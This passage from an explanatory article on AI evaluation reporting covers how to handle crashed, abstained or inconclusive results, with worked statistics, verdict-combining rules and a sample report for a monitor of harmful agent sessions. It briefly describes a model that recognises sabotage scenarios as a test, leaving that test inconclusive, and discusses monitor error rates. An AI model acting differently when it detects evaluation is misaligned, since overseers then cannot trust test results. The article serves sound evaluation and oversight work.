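- which scores would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and whether they chose these scores before the test.

In one of the paper's invented examples, a score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. A score of 60% or more is only some evidence that the model has it, so the evaluators have committed to treating it as an intermediate result that requires further testing.

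STREAM's summary checklist has no item for crashed runs or answers that nobody could score. This omission could matter when a score is close to a cut-off. In another of the paper's examples, human graders exclude 7% of a model's answers because they cannot agree on them. Suppose a test with a 60% cut-off loses 7% of its answers this way, and the model scores 58% on the rest. Its score on the whole test could be anywhere from 54% to 61%, so the evaluators could not be sure it was below the cut-off.

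*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that gathers what developers and testers have already published, because evaluators have seldom been willing to fill in long forms. Across 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), the median benchmark had entries in only 10.7% of its documentation fields. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

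The framework behind these cards covers run logs and differences between runs, but it has no group of items specifically for missing or undecided results. Software cannot recover a number that nobody published. If a report does not mention crashed runs, readers cannot tell whether there were none or nobody counted them. Evaluators should therefore write "0 crashed runs" when none crashed.

In January 2026 the US government's CAISI released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that one of the draft's three sections covers analysing and reporting results. A guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on this draft and recommends that evaluators keep complete logs, sort failed runs by type, record any problems and decide whether to repeat the affected runs. If a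 model mentions being tested, the Network's guide recommends reporting this beside the score and discussing how it might affect the result. The Network's guide does not cover how to interpret results, so it gives no rule for what to conclude when doubt remains.

All of this guidance is voluntary, as STARD was for the radiologists. CAISI's work continues under the name CAISSI. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a further draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task.

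### "Not evaluated" and "nothing detected"

A report should also separate cases that evaluators could not test from cases that they tested and found nothing in. Zhu and Chang (2026) demonstrate this in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* with a simulated system that makes decisions under changing demand. They divided the system into 24 components and ran it at three levels of demand, giving 72 combinations. They then planted faults and checked whether these showed up in summary records of the system's behaviour.

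The system's own decisions determine how much it uses each component. If it hardly uses one, the records will look normal whether or not that component has a fault. Zhu and Chang therefore divided the records for each combination into 15 parts and scored the combination only if at least 14 parts contained enough data. Of the 72 combinations, 55 met this condition. They excluded one more because too few parts had enough data in both the normal records and the new records being compared with them. They reported the 18 unscored combinations as abstentions, not as fault-free.

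Even for the 54 faults that remained, "nothing detected" could be very weak evidence that no fault was present. When a planted fault affected about 15% of a component's normal activity, the method detected none of the 54. At 50% it detected 35 or 37, depending on how the researchers had placed the faults, and at 95% it detected all 54. A report of "nothing detected" should therefore state how large a problem had to be for the test to find it.

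Zhu and Chang also ran the method without planted faults, to see whether it raised false alarms. Twenty of the 24 components had enough data, and the method made no false detection in any of them. This does not prove that the rate of false detections is zero. If the true rate is p and the components are independent, the chance of seeing none in 20 is (1 − p)^20. The upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

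(1 − p)^20 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139.

If the true rate of false detections were 13.9%, a test of 20 components would still produce none 5% of the time. At any higher rate, that result would be less likely, so the researchers can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 13.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this bound, in this case 15%. Evaluators would need 299 cases without a false detection to lower the bound to 1%.

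As with refused runs, counting the four untested components as clean would make the bound misleadingly low, at 11.7%. Using the 54 combinations instead of the 20 components would lower the bound to 5.4%, but results for the same component at different levels of demand are related, so the combinations are not 54 independent tests. Zhu and Chang based their main claim on the 20 components. Their bound was below the 20% limit they set in advance, but that limit would be far too loose for many monitors. A monitor that wrongly flagged 20% of the 9,900 harmless sessions in the running example would raise 1,980 false alarms.

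A separate alarm checked whether the system's current behaviour still resembled the reference records, which the researchers had built at the middle level of demand. It went off for 29 of the 45 sets of records that contained no fault. All 29 came from the other two levels, where the reference no longer fitted, and none came from the 15 sets at the middle level. Such an alarm means that the comparison may be invalid and that someone should update the reference. It is not evidence of a fault, so it would be misleading to report the result as a false-alarm rate of 64%.

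The study used one small simulator, and Zhu and Chang warn against applying its thresholds elsewhere. Their method needs records known to be free of faults, which many real systems lack. They did not test whether it could locate a fault, or whether updating an outdated reference would make the comparison valid again. Abstentions may also be concentrated in rarely used components, leaving problems that affect only a few users untested. Zhu and Chang suggest checking for this by reporting abstentions separately for each relevant group.

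### Combining several results into one verdict

A developer may require a model to pass several tests. If one of them is inconclusive, the overall verdict follows from a three-valued version of "and":

- If the model fails any test, the overall verdict is "fail".
- If it passes every test, the overall verdict is "pass".
- In all other cases, the overall verdict is "inconclusive".

An undecided test could still end in a pass or a fail. The result won't change the overall verdict if the model has already failed another test, but if the model has passed all the others, the verdict depends on the undecided one.

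Software testers use a similar rule. ETSI's *The Testing and Test Control Notation version 3* (2021) defines TTCN-3, a standard language for writing tests. It ranks verdicts from best to worst as pass, inconclusive, fail and error, where "error" means the test system itself broke down. The overall verdict is the worst one so far, so a later result cannot improve it.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model without extra safeguards only if it passes four tests. It passes the first two, on biological weapons and cyberattacks. The third, on sabotage, is inconclusive because the model recognised the scenarios as a test. The server crashes during the fourth, on fraud. The first row of the table shows these results, and the other rows show what could happen next or what could have happened instead.

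| | Biology | Cyber | Sabotage | Fraud | Three-valued "and" | TTCN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First results | Pass | Pass | Inconclusive | Error | Inconclusive | Error |
| The model passes the fraud test on a rerun | Pass | Pass | Inconclusive | Pass | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| The model fails the fraud test on a rerun | Pass | Pass | Inconclusive | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| The model had failed the cyber test at the start | Pass | Fail | Inconclusive | Error | Fail | Error |

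The fraud test is worth repeating because it could reveal a failure, but it cannot produce an overall pass until someone settles the sabotage question. If the developer left out the sabotage test in the second row, it could announce that the model had passed three out of three tests.

The two rules give different results in the last row. Ranking an error below a failure makes sense when all the tests run on the same equipment, because the fault that caused the error may also have caused the failure. If the four tests ran separately, a crash in the fraud test is no reason to doubt a failure in the cyber test, so the developer should report a failure and list the crash beside it.

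The more tests an evaluation includes, the more often its overall verdict will be inconclusive. If each test independently has a 10% chance of being inconclusive and the model passes all the others, the overall verdict is inconclusive 34% of the time with four tests and 88% of the time with 20. Zhu and Chang recommend publishing a separate result for each question and no overall verdict. A release decision needs a single answer, but readers should also get the separate results, since an overall "inconclusive" could mean that one test was inconclusive or that 20 were.

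### A minimal report

The following report is for the invented monitor of 10,000 agent sessions. It uses the earlier figures for crashes, ambiguous sessions and the second test, and assumes that the reference standard gave a definite result for every session.

**Results of the monitor**

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Cleared | 8 | 9,400 | 9,408 |
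| Cannot determine | 12 | 480 | 492 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

**Undecided sessions by reason**

| Reason | Sessions | Harmful | Blocked after the second test | Released after the second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor crashed (invalid result) | 200 | 2 | 12, of which 2 harmful | 188, none harmful |
| Behaviour ambiguous (valid result) | 292 | 10 | 23, of which 9 harmful | 269, of which 1 harmful |

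**Summary**

| | |
|---|---|
| Coverage | 95.1% of all sessions; 88% of harmful ones and 95.2% of harmless ones |
| Sensitivity of the monitor | 80% to 92%, depending on the undecided sessions; 71% to 96% with sampling uncertainty |
| Specificity of the monitor | 94.9% to 99.8%, depending on the undecided sessions; 94.5% to 99.9% with sampling uncertainty |
| Rule set in advance | Hold every undecided session, run the second test, and block the session if that test flags it |
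| Action taken | Blocked 135 sessions and released 9,865 |
| Outcome | Blocked 91 of 100 harmful sessions and 44 of 9,900 harmless ones |

Readers who disagree with the operator's choices can recalculate the figures. For example, someone who expects the crashes to stop after a software update could leave those sessions out, which changes the sensitivity range to 82–92%.

In ordinary use, the operator will not know which sessions were harmful and has to estimate the first two columns by checking a random sample from each row. If reviewers check 300 of the cleared sessions and find no harm, up to 1% of the cleared sessions could still be harmful, by the same calculation as for Zhu and Chang's components. That would be 94 sessions, more than the 80 harmful ones the monitor flagged. The report should therefore give the sample size and the upper bound instead of only "no harm found".
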